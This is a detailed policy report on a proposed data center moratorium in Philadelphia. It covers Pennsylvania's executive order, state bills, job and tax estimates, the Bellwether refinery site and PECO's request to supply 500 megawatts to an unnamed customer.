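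At the Bellwether District, HRP made a community benefits commitment and Philly Thrive refused to sign it, so a requirement to offer an agreement would not have changed the outcome. Residents gain bargaining power when the developer needs their consent, but GRID appears to require an offer without giving neighbors a veto.

It is unclear how many developers have signed a consent agreement with DEP. Robinson reported progress on other parts of the order in *Executive Order 2026-05*, a September slide presentation from the governor's office. The state had removed all data center proposals from Fast Track and published a map of the projects that had engaged with DEP. Officials could take these steps without any developer's cooperation. The number of signed agreements would be a much better measure of whether Shapiro's incentives work, because a developer that signs is giving something up.

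There are fewer projects than the public argument might suggest. Shapiro's order cites reports of more than 100 proposed data centers in Pennsylvania, but DEP had received permit applications connected with only 20 when he signed it. Another 14 locations, some operating and some in development, already held the tax exemption. The order describes most of the proposals as "speculative in nature, with no identified end user." That helps Parker's case a little, since a rumored project may never be built. It also means a city can hear very little about a project until the developer finds a customer.

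### More disclosure, but only from the state

Agencies under the governor may no longer use nondisclosure agreements in connection with data center projects, which immediately helps residents who want to know what is planned near them. In earlier deals, a company could ask officials to keep its name or plans secret while it chose a site.

The ban does not cover private companies or the city government, which the governor does not run. HRP could still sign a confidentiality agreement with a possible tenant, and PECO could sign one with a customer. The silence about the Bellwether District that the coalition complains of in its petition can therefore continue. DEP's map will not help until a developer approaches a state agency. Parker or Council could adopt a similar ban for city departments, which would be easy while there is no project to keep secret.

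The state will also collect better figures. By July 1, 2027, and every year after that, operating data centers must report their monthly electricity, natural gas and water use, along with their parent company's name and a forecast of the next year's demand. State law already required these reports, and the order directs DEP to tell operators that they must comply. The figures could settle some of the arguments in Philadelphia about how much water a large data center uses, but the mayor's task force must deliver its own report one day before the first of these reports are due. The task force could ask operators for the same information earlier or update its findings afterwards.

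### What the state order cannot do

Shapiro's order does not ban any data centers. A developer that obtains local approval and satisfies environmental law can build one of any size, whether or not it signs the agreement.

The order also gives residents no right they can enforce. Its final provisions rule out any new legal claim against the state or its agencies, so neighbors who believed that DEP had skipped a step could not sue based on the order alone. The consent agreements should be firmer because they bind the developer by contract, but DEP is the other party to each contract, so residents would have to rely on it to enforce the terms.

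Some of the promised protections are only requests to other bodies. In his order, Shapiro blames data centers for much of the recent rise in regional power costs and directs his special counsel for energy affordability to urge the state's Public Utility Commission to charge data centers for the costs they cause and to cut their power first in an emergency, unless they have secured new supply of their own. The commission is independent and can decline. DEP must also consider whether the rules on backup generators adequately address many generators running close together, and then recommend changes, which would have to go through the usual rulemaking process.

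The order's largest gap for Philadelphia is its dependence on local decisions. Shapiro's office presented the order as a way to give municipalities a greater say, a claim that Fair Shake Environmental Legal Services and PennFuture's *Governor Shapiro's Data Center Executive Order* quotes at the start of a guide for communities. DEP must wait for local approval before it issues a permit, which strengthens a township with a strict ordinance. The provision also covers Philadelphia, because it extends to zoning that a city adopts under home rule, the power of some local governments to write their own charters. But if Philadelphia's code does not mention data centers, the city may have few grounds to withhold approval.

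DEP also has a smaller role in Philadelphia than elsewhere. The city's Air Management Services issues most air permits there, including those for large generators. Shapiro addressed his instructions to DEP, so a developer in the city might avoid part of the process that would apply in the suburbs. City officials could close this gap by asking developers for the same commitments.

Shapiro told the state's Department of Community and Economic Development to prepare best practices on zoning standards and community benefit agreements, and Philadelphia could save time by borrowing from them. Opponents may not trust the department's guidance, because its work includes attracting business to Pennsylvania.

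### The bills in Harrisburg

That distrust has already changed one bill. Representative Kyle Donahue, a Democrat from Lackawanna County, began work on House Bill 2151 after a heated zoning hearing in his district. The bill would give municipalities a model ordinance for data centers. His first version had the Department of Community and Economic Development write the model, and his constituents objected. He rewrote the bill to avoid any appearance of industry pressure, PhillyVoice reported. Shapiro has since assigned the same department a similar task by executive order.

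Donahue is reluctant to pursue blanket bans, and his model ordinance bill is probably the clearest legislative version of the case for rules without a pause. The House passed it in April by 104 votes to 95, with only two Republicans in favor. Campaigners for a moratorium also opposed it. Food & Water Watch's *PA House Passes Model Ordinance to Speed Data Center Development* (2026) called the bill a threat to the zoning process that dozens of communities had used to stop projects. A model ordinance can help a small township without planning staff, but it also shows the township how to allow a data center, and Food & Water Watch wants townships to be able to refuse. Philadelphia has professional planners, so it needs a model less than most places.

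Other House Democrats have concluded that local governments need time as well as rules. Under the state's Municipalities Planning Code, according to Pennsylvania House Democrats, a municipality can get time to plan only by formally declaring its own zoning ordinance invalid, which it can do only once every three years. Even then, a developer can defeat the attempt by filing an application before the municipality finishes. Representative Paul Friel, who supports House Bill 2496, said local governments needed "breathing room to plan" and protection from developers' "race to file."

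Friel's argument is close to the coalition's at City Hall, and it comes from legislators trying to regulate data centers. The choice between rules and a pause therefore seems partly false, since a government may need a short pause to write good rules. But his bill responds to a weakness in a planning code that does not apply in Philadelphia, so the city would probably have to create any pause itself.

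## The case for building: jobs, taxes and demand for computing

Most supporters of data centers accept government regulation but object to a moratorium because it would stop construction work and tax revenue along with any harm. Nobody has proposed a hyperscale data center in Philadelphia, so the argument for one and many of the figures behind it come mostly from union leaders, business groups and developers with projects elsewhere. Supporters' strongest argument is construction jobs. A finished data center would employ few people, and Philadelphia would probably collect much less tax from it than the Virginia counties that supporters cite collect from theirs.

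### Who wants to build

Ryan Boyer leads the Philadelphia Building & Construction Trades Council, the umbrella group for the city's construction unions. In *Building Philadelphia's Future*, a 2025 article addressed partly to contractors, he listed data centers among the "innovative projects" coming to the region. He separately praised the redevelopment of the old refinery as a source of green energy and logistics jobs. He wrote the article before the campaign reached City Hall and does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium since.

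His opinion would matter to Mayor Parker because he was a crucial supporter of her 2023 campaign, according to the local news site Billy Penn (2025). In October 2025 he told a business lunch that he hoped to see a gas-fired power plant at the Bellwether District and was discussing it with the chief executives of HRP, PECO and the city's gas utility. HRP would not confirm this. His remarks suggest he would welcome heavy construction on the site, though they are not evidence of a data center project.

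Other unions have been more explicit. In a June letter to a New Jersey congressman, the United Association (2026), which represents more than 400,000 plumbers and pipefitters, called a national moratorium a "short-sighted solution." IBEW's *'Essential to the Future of AI'* (2026) urges members of the electricians' union to lobby Congress against bans. But the union also wants strong labor standards, and it wants data center owners to pay their fair share so that other electricity customers don't have to cover it.

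The PA Chamber, Pennsylvania's main business lobby, has been blunter. Its *No Technology Pledge* asks opponents whether they would give up the technology that data centers power, and proposes adding such a pledge to any bill that would ban data centers. The Chamber of Commerce for Greater Philadelphia appears to have said nothing publicly about the city's moratorium.

That local silence may mean only that there is no contract to defend yet. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*, that union members often turn up when a project comes before a town, and are sometimes the only people who speak in favor. July's one-sided Planning Commission meeting therefore doesn't show council members that a proposal would have no supporters.

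### Construction work

City planner Amy Boyd told the commission that building a data center employs up to 1,500 well-paid union workers. "Up to" implies that 1,500 is the peak, so the average would be lower. If construction took two years and employed 1,000 people on average, it would provide 2,000 worker-years, as much work as 200 permanent employees would do in a decade. These jobs are temporary, as opponents say, but so are nearly all construction jobs. Electricians make careers out of a series of them, and unions need a steady supply to train apprentices.

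The data center boom has helped unions elsewhere. Boilermakers Local 154, in southwestern Pennsylvania, recruited no apprentices for four years and is now assembling a class of more than 200, Levy reported. A union official in Columbus, Ohio, estimated that data centers account for at least 40% of his members' hours. More than 1,800 tradespeople are working on an energy and data center campus at a former coal plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania, according to *How 1,800 local tradespeople are powering Pennsylvania's ultimate energy and data innovation*, an admiring opinion column in the Washington Examiner.

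Some of the larger job claims need more care. Brian O'Neill's company commissioned a study of his plan for a data center at a former steel mill in Plymouth Township. A press release about the study, Barchart's *New Economic Analysis Shows That Blocking the Plymouth Township Data Center*, claims 15,000 construction jobs. That is ten times the planners' maximum for a building of about two million square feet. The study may count each year of work as a separate job, or include jobs away from the site.

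Consultants usually produce such totals with an input-output model, which adds up three kinds of employment, as *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains:

- direct jobs, at the site itself
- indirect jobs, at its suppliers
- induced jobs, in the shops and services where all these workers spend their pay

The modeler estimates the last two by applying multipliers to the direct activity. If 200 direct jobs supported another 300 in the region, the reported total would be 500.

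In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, economist Michael Hicks points out the main weakness of these models, which is that they estimate gross effects and so count every data center job as new to the region. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center, the model counts the job gained but leaves out the vacancy at the hospital. This problem is worse when skilled workers are scarce, and Levy found unions scrambling to recruit them.

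The jobs would not necessarily go to people near the site. Snell (2021), the business manager of Steamfitters Local 420, told state senators that the local covers Philadelphia, its surrounding counties and the Allentown and Reading areas. He has since promoted data centers as years of work for his members, according to a summary by the United Association, but they can also work in Bucks County. The regional planning commission, DVRPC, counted seven proposed data centers across Greater Philadelphia in March 2026 (*New Report Examines Data Centers, Provides Planning Insights for Local Governments*). As long as the suburbs keep building, local unions would lose less work from a moratorium inside the city than the 1,500 figure implies.

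Rob Bair, president of the state building trades council, told Levy that communities should ask technology companies for what they need instead of refusing outright. "If you don't ask, you're never gonna get," he said. Philly Thrive could reply that it asked HRP for stronger commitments and didn't get them.

### Permanent jobs

At the planners' rate of one worker per 5,000 square feet, a data center of one million square feet would employ 200 people. By the same estimate, a standard warehouse of that size would employ about 1,540.

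The warehouse figure looks high. It implies one worker for every 650 square feet, which fits a busy fulfillment center better than a building that mainly stores goods. But even with one worker per 2,000 square feet, a one-million-square-foot warehouse would employ 500 people.

Planning Commissioner Pat Eiding, a former leader of the Philadelphia AFL-CIO, the city's labor federation, thought the staff had undercounted data center jobs. He doubted that the estimate included all the maintenance "that goes on in these critical facilities," and asked for research on the hours involved. His doubt is reasonable, because outside contractors may service the cooling and electrical equipment without appearing on the owner's payroll. Even if contractors doubled the workforce to 400, the data center would employ about a quarter as many people as the planners' warehouse.

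The estimate could also be too high. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Human reporters explain why AI data centers are so controversial*, even the largest data centers usually employ fewer than 150 people, and developers of some Pennsylvania projects expect to hire 30 to 70. The jobs can pay well. Amazon has advertised technician jobs at its Salem Township site, near Wilkes-Barre, with starting salaries of $50,000 to $152,000.

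Philadelphia taxes wages, at about 3.7% for residents, so the number of workers affects the city's budget as well as its residents. The comparison below assumes average pay of $100,000 in the data center and $45,000 in the warehouse.

| One million square feet | Data center | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent workers | 200 | 1,540 |
| Total pay per year | $20 million | $69 million |
| City wage tax per year | about $0.7 million | about $2.6 million |

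Construction would briefly reverse the result. A thousand tradespeople earning $100,000 each would pay more than $3 million a year in wage tax while working in the city.

### What economists have measured

Independent studies generally find that data centers create some local jobs. It is hard to know what would have happened without the data centers, because companies build in places with good power, land and fiber-optic connections, and those places may have been growing anyway.

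Economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright dealt with this in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* by comparing places that received a data center with places where a company announced one and then canceled it. Employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade, but from a small base. They estimate a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, no change in wages, and a 2% to 5% increase in home prices. They had only 52 canceled projects to compare, and the local problems that ended some of them could also have affected employment. Still, their job estimate is close to the Philadelphia planners' 200.

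Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found larger effects. They estimate that a data center's arrival raises county employment by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, according to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* Metropolitan counties gained jobs and businesses, while rural counties had no measurable gain in either. They attribute this to the contractors, engineers and suppliers already working in metropolitan areas, which keeps more of the spending there.

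That is encouraging for Philadelphia, but the percentage can't apply directly to such a large city. Philadelphia has roughly 700,000 jobs, and 3.5% of them would be nearly 25,000, far more than one data center could plausibly account for.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found gains in employment, the number of businesses and total income. They predicted each county's data center growth by combining the growth of data centers abroad, which no American county could have caused, with two older characteristics of the county: its distance from long-haul fiber-optic lines and its share of the country's college-educated urban population in 1980. Construction employment rose most in the early years, while the gain in data-processing jobs lasted longest.

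Their method avoids the problem of companies choosing promising places, but counties with many college-educated residents in 1980 may have prospered after 1995 for reasons unrelated to data centers. Their data also stop in 2020, before the boom in building data centers for AI.

The Brookings estimate is probably the best guide for one building in Philadelphia, since it gives a number of jobs and agrees with what data centers report hiring. Unions and developers can fairly call the effect positive, but it is small for a city this size. The home price increase would help homeowners in Grays Ferry but make it harder for renters to buy.

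### Tax revenue

Supporters of data centers often cite Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, as an example of how they can help a local budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that data centers provided nearly half of the county's property tax revenue in 2024, and that the county says it receives $26 from them for every $1 it spends on services for them. Neighboring Prince William County collected more than $293 million from 44 data centers, an average of almost $7 million each. Data centers make little use of public services such as schools, so a county can spend most of this money on its residents.

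Philadelphia could not expect the same return. Loudoun taxes the computer equipment inside the buildings, which can be worth more than the buildings and which companies replace every few years. Philadelphia's property tax covers land and buildings but not servers. Loudoun also has far more data centers and about a quarter as many residents, so one or two buildings could not fund Philadelphia's schools to the same extent.

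O'Neill's Plymouth Township study may be a closer guide, although his company paid for it. It projects that a building of 1.95 million square feet would generate $424 million in new tax revenue over 20 years, with most of the money going to the local school district. That is about $11 million a year per million square feet. Philadelphia's rates and assessments differ, but its school district also receives more than half of the property tax, so a fully taxed data center could provide useful money for schools.

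A data center at the Bellwether District might not be fully taxed. The site is in a Keystone Opportunity Zone, where Pennsylvania and its local governments waive many taxes, including property tax, to attract companies to neglected land. Council voted in 2024 to make these breaks available there for another ten years. If a data center qualified for all of them, the city might receive little property tax from it until they expired. The city could get more money from a data center at Grant Avenue, where it owns the land and could negotiate a price or rent.

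The state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment would reduce public revenue further. Philadelphia adds a 2% local sales tax to the state's 6% and generally follows the state's exemptions, so the city could forgo up to $20 million in tax on every $1 billion of servers.

Philadelphia's construction unions helped win the state exemption. In a statement published by PhillyVoice, John Dougherty, who then led the city's building trades, gave much of the credit to the political director of his electricians' local. According to the same article, Virginia, which had a similar exemption, had created more than 45,000 jobs and attracted $10 billion in investment since 2017, or about one job for every $222,000. A hyperscale data center often costs more than $1 billion and may employ fewer than 100 people, so most of those jobs cannot have been permanent positions inside data centers.

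Tax breaks probably don't determine where most hyperscale data centers are built, though they do for some data centers. In those cases, supporters could argue that the break costs nothing because the project would otherwise go to another state. Bahar and Wright found that incentives equaled only about 2% of construction investment in hyperscale counties, and that companies chose sites for their power, land and fiber. Virginia's data center tax exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Brookings. If Philadelphia has a site that a technology company really wants, officials may be able to insist on payments in place of the waived taxes without losing the project.

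### The refinery land

Developers often propose data centers for old industrial sites, and the argument for doing so fits the Bellwether District well. The terms of its sale to HRP prohibit homes, schools and parks. HRP plans to cover much of the contaminated soil with asphalt, which Perrin reports can be an acceptable remedy on industrial land. A data center would fit these limits and, once open, would bring far fewer trucks than the dozen warehouses HRP has envisioned.

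HRP and a previous owner, Sunoco, must clean up the site no matter who leases it, so the cleanup does not depend on a data center. The argument that data centers don't add children to schools is also much weaker here, because nobody can build housing on the site and a factory wouldn't add children either.

### National demand for computing

Supporters also argue that the country needs the computing power. According to Alvarez and colleagues, data centers in the United States used 58 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and 176 in 2023, and AI has increased demand since then. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electric bills. Union leaders have joined technology companies in describing AI as a race with China that the United States must win.

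The Cleveland Building Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) applies this to local politics, warning that communities that block data centers will "forfeit revenue, jobs, and influence" while still relying on them. The warning has some merit, since Philadelphians use AI and cloud storage, and the servers have to be near someone. The city also shares a regional power grid with the suburbs, so it could bear some of the costs of suburban data centers without being able to tax them.

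But national demand is a weak reason for any particular city to build. A Philadelphia hospital can use servers in Virginia, and the country would lose little computing power if a developer moved one project to another county. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, similarly told Levy that a union boycott would fail because "the data centers would still be getting built."

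### The price of waiting three years

McManus's remark also explains why supporters of building think a pause would cost the city money. A company that wants computing power soon may not wait three years for Philadelphia, so the city could lose the project to a suburb.

If a fully taxed data center of one million square feet would otherwise have opened at the start of the pause, a three-year delay would mean losing about $33 million in property tax, based on the Plymouth Township estimate, and 600 worker-years of permanent employment. It would also postpone about 2,000 worker-years of construction. If the developer left for good, the city would also lose the tax revenue and permanent employment from later years.

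These losses are for a hypothetical project. If there were a one-in-five chance that a developer would have built during the pause, the expected loss would be a fifth as large, or less than $7 million in property tax. At the Bellwether District, the Keystone Opportunity Zone could reduce that to almost nothing. The expected loss from a pause therefore looks modest today, but it would rise sharply if a developer came forward with a customer and a power supply.

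The campaign responds that other employers could use the same land. "We want to grow communities, not data centers," Hannah Sassaman told 6abc at the rally. A beverage manufacturer and a nuclear-medicine business have already committed to the Bellwether District, so HRP does not need a data center to find tenants. Parker is also speeding up permits for defense, port and industrial contractors in the area through a program called Lower South Philly.

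Developers could struggle to finance alternatives to data centers. A businessperson named Lloyd told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that data centers, apartment buildings and senior housing were the only projects in the Philadelphia market that could get financing. He described a life sciences project that had commitments from tenants but could not attract investors, and blamed hyperscale data centers for "crowding-out" other kinds of building. If he is right, land that the city closes to data centers could stand empty for a while. A local moratorium would not redirect the money to laboratories, because investors could put it into data centers elsewhere.

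The Bellwether District also has room for both a data center and manufacturers. The Planning Commission looked for sites of more than 40 acres, and a 40-acre data center would take up about 3% of the district. A 250-acre campus like Amazon's in Bucks County would take up almost a fifth, making it much harder to avoid choosing between data centers and other employers.

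## Is a large data center planned in Philadelphia?

City officials know of no application to build a large data center, but someone has asked for enough electricity to run one. PECO has told PJM, the regional grid operator, that a new customer in the Philadelphia area wants 140 megawatts in 2029 and 500 by 2034. PECO plans to build a substation named Bellwether to serve that customer, and a trade publication reported that it would supply a data center. HRP has not announced a data center tenant for the Bellwether District, at the old refinery, but the electricity request and substation plans make the idea of one there more than a rumor.

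### How the planners found two sites

For the July briefing, Planning Commission staff looked for vacant sites larger than 40 acres in industrial zones, commission spokesperson Bruce Bohri told Perrin. Only the Bellwether District and the Grant Avenue site qualified. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a developer would have to combine properties and get the zoning changed to build anywhere else.

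These conditions identify land where a very large data center would fit. They leave out power and fiber-optic connections, which the Brookings economists found important to companies choosing a site, so the planners' list is a poor guide to where a company would want to build.

The list also covers only the largest projects. A one-story building of 100,000 square feet would be hyperscale by the commission's measure, but its footprint would be about 2.3 acres, which many industrial lots in the city could hold. If Council wrote a moratorium or zoning rule for only the two named sites, it would not cover those lots.

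According to Kariuki, officials still knew of no proposal for either site in mid-September, but some coverage already treated the idea as a project. A photo caption in WHYY's report on the rally described Sonya Sanders as speaking "against the project."

### The Grant Avenue site

There is very little evidence of a plan for a large data center at 2600 Grant Avenue. The city's denial in July covered only its current intentions, but PECO's presentations to PJM between November 2025 and August 2026 include no request from a large new customer in Northeast Philadelphia.

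City ownership also makes it harder to plan a data center in secret. The city would have to agree to sell or lease the land, which generally requires a City Council ordinance, with a bill, a hearing and a vote. A private landowner can negotiate with a technology company for years without telling anyone. Northeast residents would probably learn of a data center there well before construction, while people in Grays Ferry might first learn of one from a permit application.

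### The Bellwether District

The refinery site covers nearly 2% of Philadelphia's land, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania. Refining in the city began in 1865, six years after the country's first productive oil well, and by 1891 Philadelphia supplied 35% of US petroleum exports (Bagenstose, 2026, *Petrodelphia Spotlights Philly's Pivotal Role in the Oil Industry*). The refinery was the last remnant of that industry when an explosion and fire closed it in 2019.

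Its owner, Philadelphia Energy Solutions, had bought it from Sunoco in 2012. During the bankruptcy that followed the fire, a company hoping to restart refining made a better financial offer, Perrin reports, but the site went to HRP in 2020. People who had wanted a park, housing or a mixed neighborhood on the land had little say in the bankruptcy court.

The property's deed had already ruled out most of those ideas by banning homes, schools and parks. That ban dates from 2012, when Sunoco, with approval from DEP, the state environmental agency, also limited the land to energy and chemical production. Read literally, that limit would have kept out both a data center and HRP's warehouses. A 2020 agreement removed the limit so that HRP could buy the site, but kept the ban on homes, schools and parks. The deed restrictions that Perrin describes therefore no longer prevent a data center.

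The cleanup is unlikely to stop a data center either. Pennsylvania's land recycling law, Act 2, lets owners clean contaminated land to a standard that matches its planned use, which here is nonresidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bellwether District could soon announce its first tenants* (2025) reports that Sunoco is responsible for contamination up to 2012 and HRP for anything later. HRP is installing barriers to keep underground vapors out of work areas.

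Sunoco is allowed to leave up to 2,240 parts per million of lead in soil that isn't covered by a building or asphalt, more than twice the state's usual nonresidential limit of 1,000. DEP considers that level protective for people who work there. Marilyn Howarth, a University of Pennsylvania physician who has long studied the site's contamination, disagrees, as do the environmental engineer Mira Olson and Russell Zerbo of the Clean Air Council. Olson also warned that water can get through cracks in asphalt and carry pollutants offsite. Their objections apply to any tenant, and a data center would expose fewer workers than most.

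HRP has described a different kind of development, with about 14 buildings on a 750-acre industrial campus and a series of smaller ones on a 250-acre innovation campus originally intended mostly for life sciences companies. It expects 14 million square feet of buildings and 19,000 permanent jobs, or one job for about every 740 square feet. A data center would make that number of jobs harder to reach, because two million square feet of data center would employ 400 people at the planners' rate, compared with about 2,700 at HRP's average. That gives HRP a reason to hesitate, although its jobs projection is not binding.

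The site still has plenty of room. HRP has built two warehouses, of 326,000 and 727,000 square feet. In October 2025 it applied for a permit for a 1.4-million-square-foot building for DrinkPAK, which makes canned drinks. The other major tenant is TerraPower Isotopes, a nuclear science company that will support the development of cancer treatments. In March 2026 it announced plans to lease a 250,000-square-foot building, according to *The Bellwether District* (2026), a page by Ballard Spahr, one of HRP's law firms. Together these buildings make up about a fifth of the planned floor area.

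HRP's community benefits commitment probably wouldn't keep a data center out. Philly Thrive, which negotiated separately from HRP's main Community Advisory Panel, did not win the ban on harmful construction that it wanted. Donna Henry, who runs the Southwest Community Development Corporation and sits on the panel, told Perrin she had not heard of any data center proposal there and would be very concerned about one.

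### What HRP has said

In November 2025, environmental advocate Mitch Chanin asked HRP's spokesperson, Amelia Chassé Alcivar, whether the company might put a data center on the site. She answered, "I cannot confirm … I cannot deny," and urged caution about press reports that HRP had not confirmed. The petition's complaint about developers who won't confirm or deny their plans closely matches her wording.

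Her seemingly evasive answer is weak evidence of a data center, because HRP was just as guarded about other tenants. At the same meeting, she would not comment on DrinkPAK, even though HRP had applied for the permit under that company's name a month earlier. This also suggests that a permit application could reveal a tenant before HRP does.

She said more in December. Perrin reports that she told the news site Technical.ly that HRP was not building data centers without confirmed demand from a tenant, but that the firm was "certainly entertaining those conversations." This is HRP's clearest public statement on the subject, and it shows that the company was open to a data center, but not that it had found a tenant.

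Because HRP's policy is to wait for a tenant, it might not have filed an application even if it were close to a deal. As of late August 2026, HRP reported no proposal and had not commented on how likely one was.

HRP has also denied planning a "traditional power plant." The Philadelphia Inquirer pointed out that this wording might not cover cogeneration, which produces heat and electricity together on site. The denial therefore does not rule out the kind of plant that union leader Ryan Boyer said he was discussing with HRP. Such a plant could supply a data center, but it could also serve factories and laboratories.

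### The request for 500 megawatts

The best evidence of a plan is in PECO's slides for PJM's Transmission Expansion Advisory Committee, a forum where utilities describe the high-voltage lines and substations they want to build. On November 4, 2025, PECO (2025) reported that a new customer in the Philadelphia area had requested 75 megawatts in 2027 and 500 megawatts in 2029. The utility said its existing equipment could not adequately supply that much power.

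On April 7, 2026, PECO (2026) presented a solution and revised the request. The customer now wanted 140 megawatts in 2029 and the full 500 in 2034. The initial load had nearly doubled, and the dates were two and five years later than before. PECO gave no reason for the changes. The customer may have lost a tenant or changed its design, or PECO may have been unable to deliver the power by the earlier dates.

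The work would proceed in two phases:

1. PECO would run a temporary 230-kilovolt line to the customer from an existing line between its Elmwood and Grays Ferry substations. This would supply the first 140 megawatts, cost $2.5 million and enter service on December 31, 2029.
2. PECO would build the Bellwether substation on the line between Island Road and the Navy Yard, with two new connections to the customer's site. The substation would cost $172 million and enter service on June 1, 2031.

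These add up to the $174.5 million reported in RTO Insider's *PJM PC/TEAC Briefs* (2026). But PECO listed another $347.5 million of work elsewhere under the same request, for a total of about $522 million. The largest item is a $181.3 million, 10-mile line from the Navy Yard to the Richmond substation, almost half of it underground. Rebuilding lines around Claymont and Edgemoor, in Delaware, would cost another $145.4 million.

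Not all of this spending depends on one customer. PECO justified the Navy Yard line partly by an expected need to give the Navy Yard a third high-voltage source. Even so, the utility has done detailed planning, down to individual circuit breakers, and it listed both phases as being in engineering. It would hardly do that in response to neighborhood gossip. (Who would pay for the work is a question for the discussion of electricity bills.)

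### Who the customer might be

RTO Insider, which covers regional grid operators, said in its report on the April meeting that the substation would serve "a data center and biotech company in the Bellwether District." PECO's slides don't name the customer or use the words "data center," so the reporter presumably learned this from the presentation by Exelon, PECO's parent.

The size of the request makes the report believable. TerraPower is probably the biotech company, and it could use only a small share of 500 megawatts. Even at 100 watts per square foot, which would be very high for most factories, its building would need 25 megawatts, or 5% of the total. Spread over all 14 million square feet that HRP plans, 500 megawatts is about 36 watts per square foot. Warehouses typically need only a few watts per square foot, so this is far too much for a site made up mostly of warehouses and light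 manufacturing. A few other industries, such as metal smelting, use power on this scale, but HRP has not suggested bringing any of them to the site.

PECO described a single customer, but RTO Insider described two companies. HRP could have made one request on behalf of several tenants, or an energy company might intend to buy the power and distribute it. If HRP made the request, it may have reserved power for a data center it hoped to attract but had not yet secured. Perrin calls the possible user a "hypothetical data center," which is consistent with that possibility.

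The customer's anonymity means little, because PECO also described a customer in Fairless Hills, Bucks County, only as "a new customer," and a filing with the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission identifies that customer's facility as a data center.

### How a power request can come before a zoning application

To approve a project, PECO needs to know how much electricity the customer wants, where and by when, while the city's zoning officials need drawings of a building. A developer doesn't have to approach PECO before the city or tell one about the other, so PECO could have spent months planning a substation for a customer the Planning Commission didn't know about.

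Developers have good reason to ask the utility for power before they seek a building permit. PECO expects to finish the Bellwether substation in 2031, five years after it presented the design, so a developer who waited for a permit could end up with a finished building and no power. An early answer from the utility also lets a developer compare sites before buying land or hiring architects.

PJM handles projects like this one through a procedure called M-3. The utility presents the need at one public meeting and its solution at a later one, and interested parties have ten days to comment after each. After an analysis to check that the chosen work would not harm the rest of the grid, the utility posts its choice, considers further comments and submits a local plan for PJM to include in its regional one. The Philadelphia request had reached the second meeting by April. The published schedule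 includes no step that requires the customer to show zoning approval.

This procedure makes the request public, though not well known. PECO's slides were on PJM's website eight months before the Planning Commission's briefing, but they were labeled PE-2025-008 and sat among pages about circuit breakers and transformers. A Grays Ferry resident would have needed to know where to look. City officials had less excuse for not knowing about the request, and when they said there was no proposal, they could have added that PECO was planning for a very large customer at one of the two sites.

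### How often such requests come to nothing

Asking for power costs far less than building a data center, so developers can make requests for projects they may never finish. A company that needs one data center can ask about sites in several utilities' territories, so its demand may appear in several forecasts. Developers may also try to secure power before finding a tenant, since land with a large connection is much easier to market.

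PECO's November 2025 presentation covered three very large customers, and they have since gone in different directions.

| Customer's location | Load in PECO's November 2025 slides | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Fairless Hills, Bucks County | 240 MW in 2027, 600 MW in 2028 | PECO planned to start construction in the second quarter of 2026 |
| Limerick, Montgomery County | 100 MW in 2029, 750 MW in 2032 | PECO withdrew the request in August 2026 |
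| Philadelphia | 75 MW in 2027, 500 MW in 2029 | PECO moved the dates to 2029 and 2034 and planned a substation |

The Limerick customer had asked for 50% more power than the Philadelphia customer, and its request was withdrawn after nine months. PECO (2026) gave no reason for the withdrawal. The Philadelphia request was not on the August withdrawal list, and PECO's May and June slides did not change it, so the April plan seems to have remained current through the summer.

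The comparison with Fairless Hills better supports the view that the Philadelphia project is real. PECO designed almost the same thing there, with temporary lines followed by a substation, at nearly the same cost. But PECO presented the Fairless Hills solution less than a month after the need, while the Philadelphia solution took five months and came with later dates.

Exelon's company-wide figures suggest that many data center requests fail even when they look serious. At the end of 2025, it counted 18 gigawatts (18,000 megawatts) of data center demand across its utilities as highly probable. The customers had paid deposits and reached a formal engineering phase, according to Utility Dive's *Exelon seeks power supply role*. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure had fallen nearly 40%, to about 11 gigawatts, Utility Dive reported. Chief financial officer Jeanne Jones said Exelon was now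 weeding out speculative projects.

It did so partly by asking customers for a larger commitment. Exelon says its transmission security agreements require large new customers to promise a certain amount of revenue before significant planning and investment take place. In June 2026 a PECO official, Tom Bonner, told a City Council hearing on electricity bills that customers must also provide a ten-year letter of credit, which PECO can draw on if they never build, or if they use less power than they promised. "The thing we're trying to avoid is building it and they don't come," he said, according to WHYY's *PECO signs agreements with data centers requiring them to pay*.

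WHYY reported that "at least" two data centers had signed agreements, one in East Whiteland and one in Falls Township (the Fairless Hills project), so a Philadelphia customer could have signed one without attracting notice. If none has, the $522 million plan is much less certain than it looks, because the customer could still leave at little cost. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission reviews these agreements. A filing for Bellwether would be the clearest sign yet that somebody intended to build, and it could come before any application to the city.

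Local conditions also make a data center in Philadelphia less likely than the power request alone suggests. Howarth told Perrin that the city's strict air rules would be a significant obstacle. Land costs more than in rural areas, and both she and Henry expected a massive public backlash. HRP must have expected it too, since the campaign began with people who live next to its property.

But HRP has a lot of unbuilt land close to high-voltage lines, and data centers are among the few projects that investors in Philadelphia have been willing to finance. A reasonable guess is that HRP has discussed the site with at least one serious data center company, and that none had committed to it by the end of the summer. It is unknown whether any talks are continuing, who the customer would be, how many buildings there would be, how large they would be, or whether the servers would be for AI.

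### How the dates compare with a three-year pause

If Council passed a three-year moratorium that began on January 1, 2027, it would expire on December 31, 2029, the day PECO expects to supply the first 140 megawatts. The dates match by coincidence, and the moratorium would harm the project more than the match suggests, because the customer would want the building finished by that day rather than only being allowed to start it.

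If the first building takes two years to construct, the developer would have to apply for city permits during 2027 and break ground around the start of 2028 to use the power on time. The Clean Air Council doesn't expect anyone to introduce rules until fall 2027, so the developer could apply before City Council passes them. Whether the old zoning would then govern the project is a legal question, but the dates give the coalition's worry about timing some basis.

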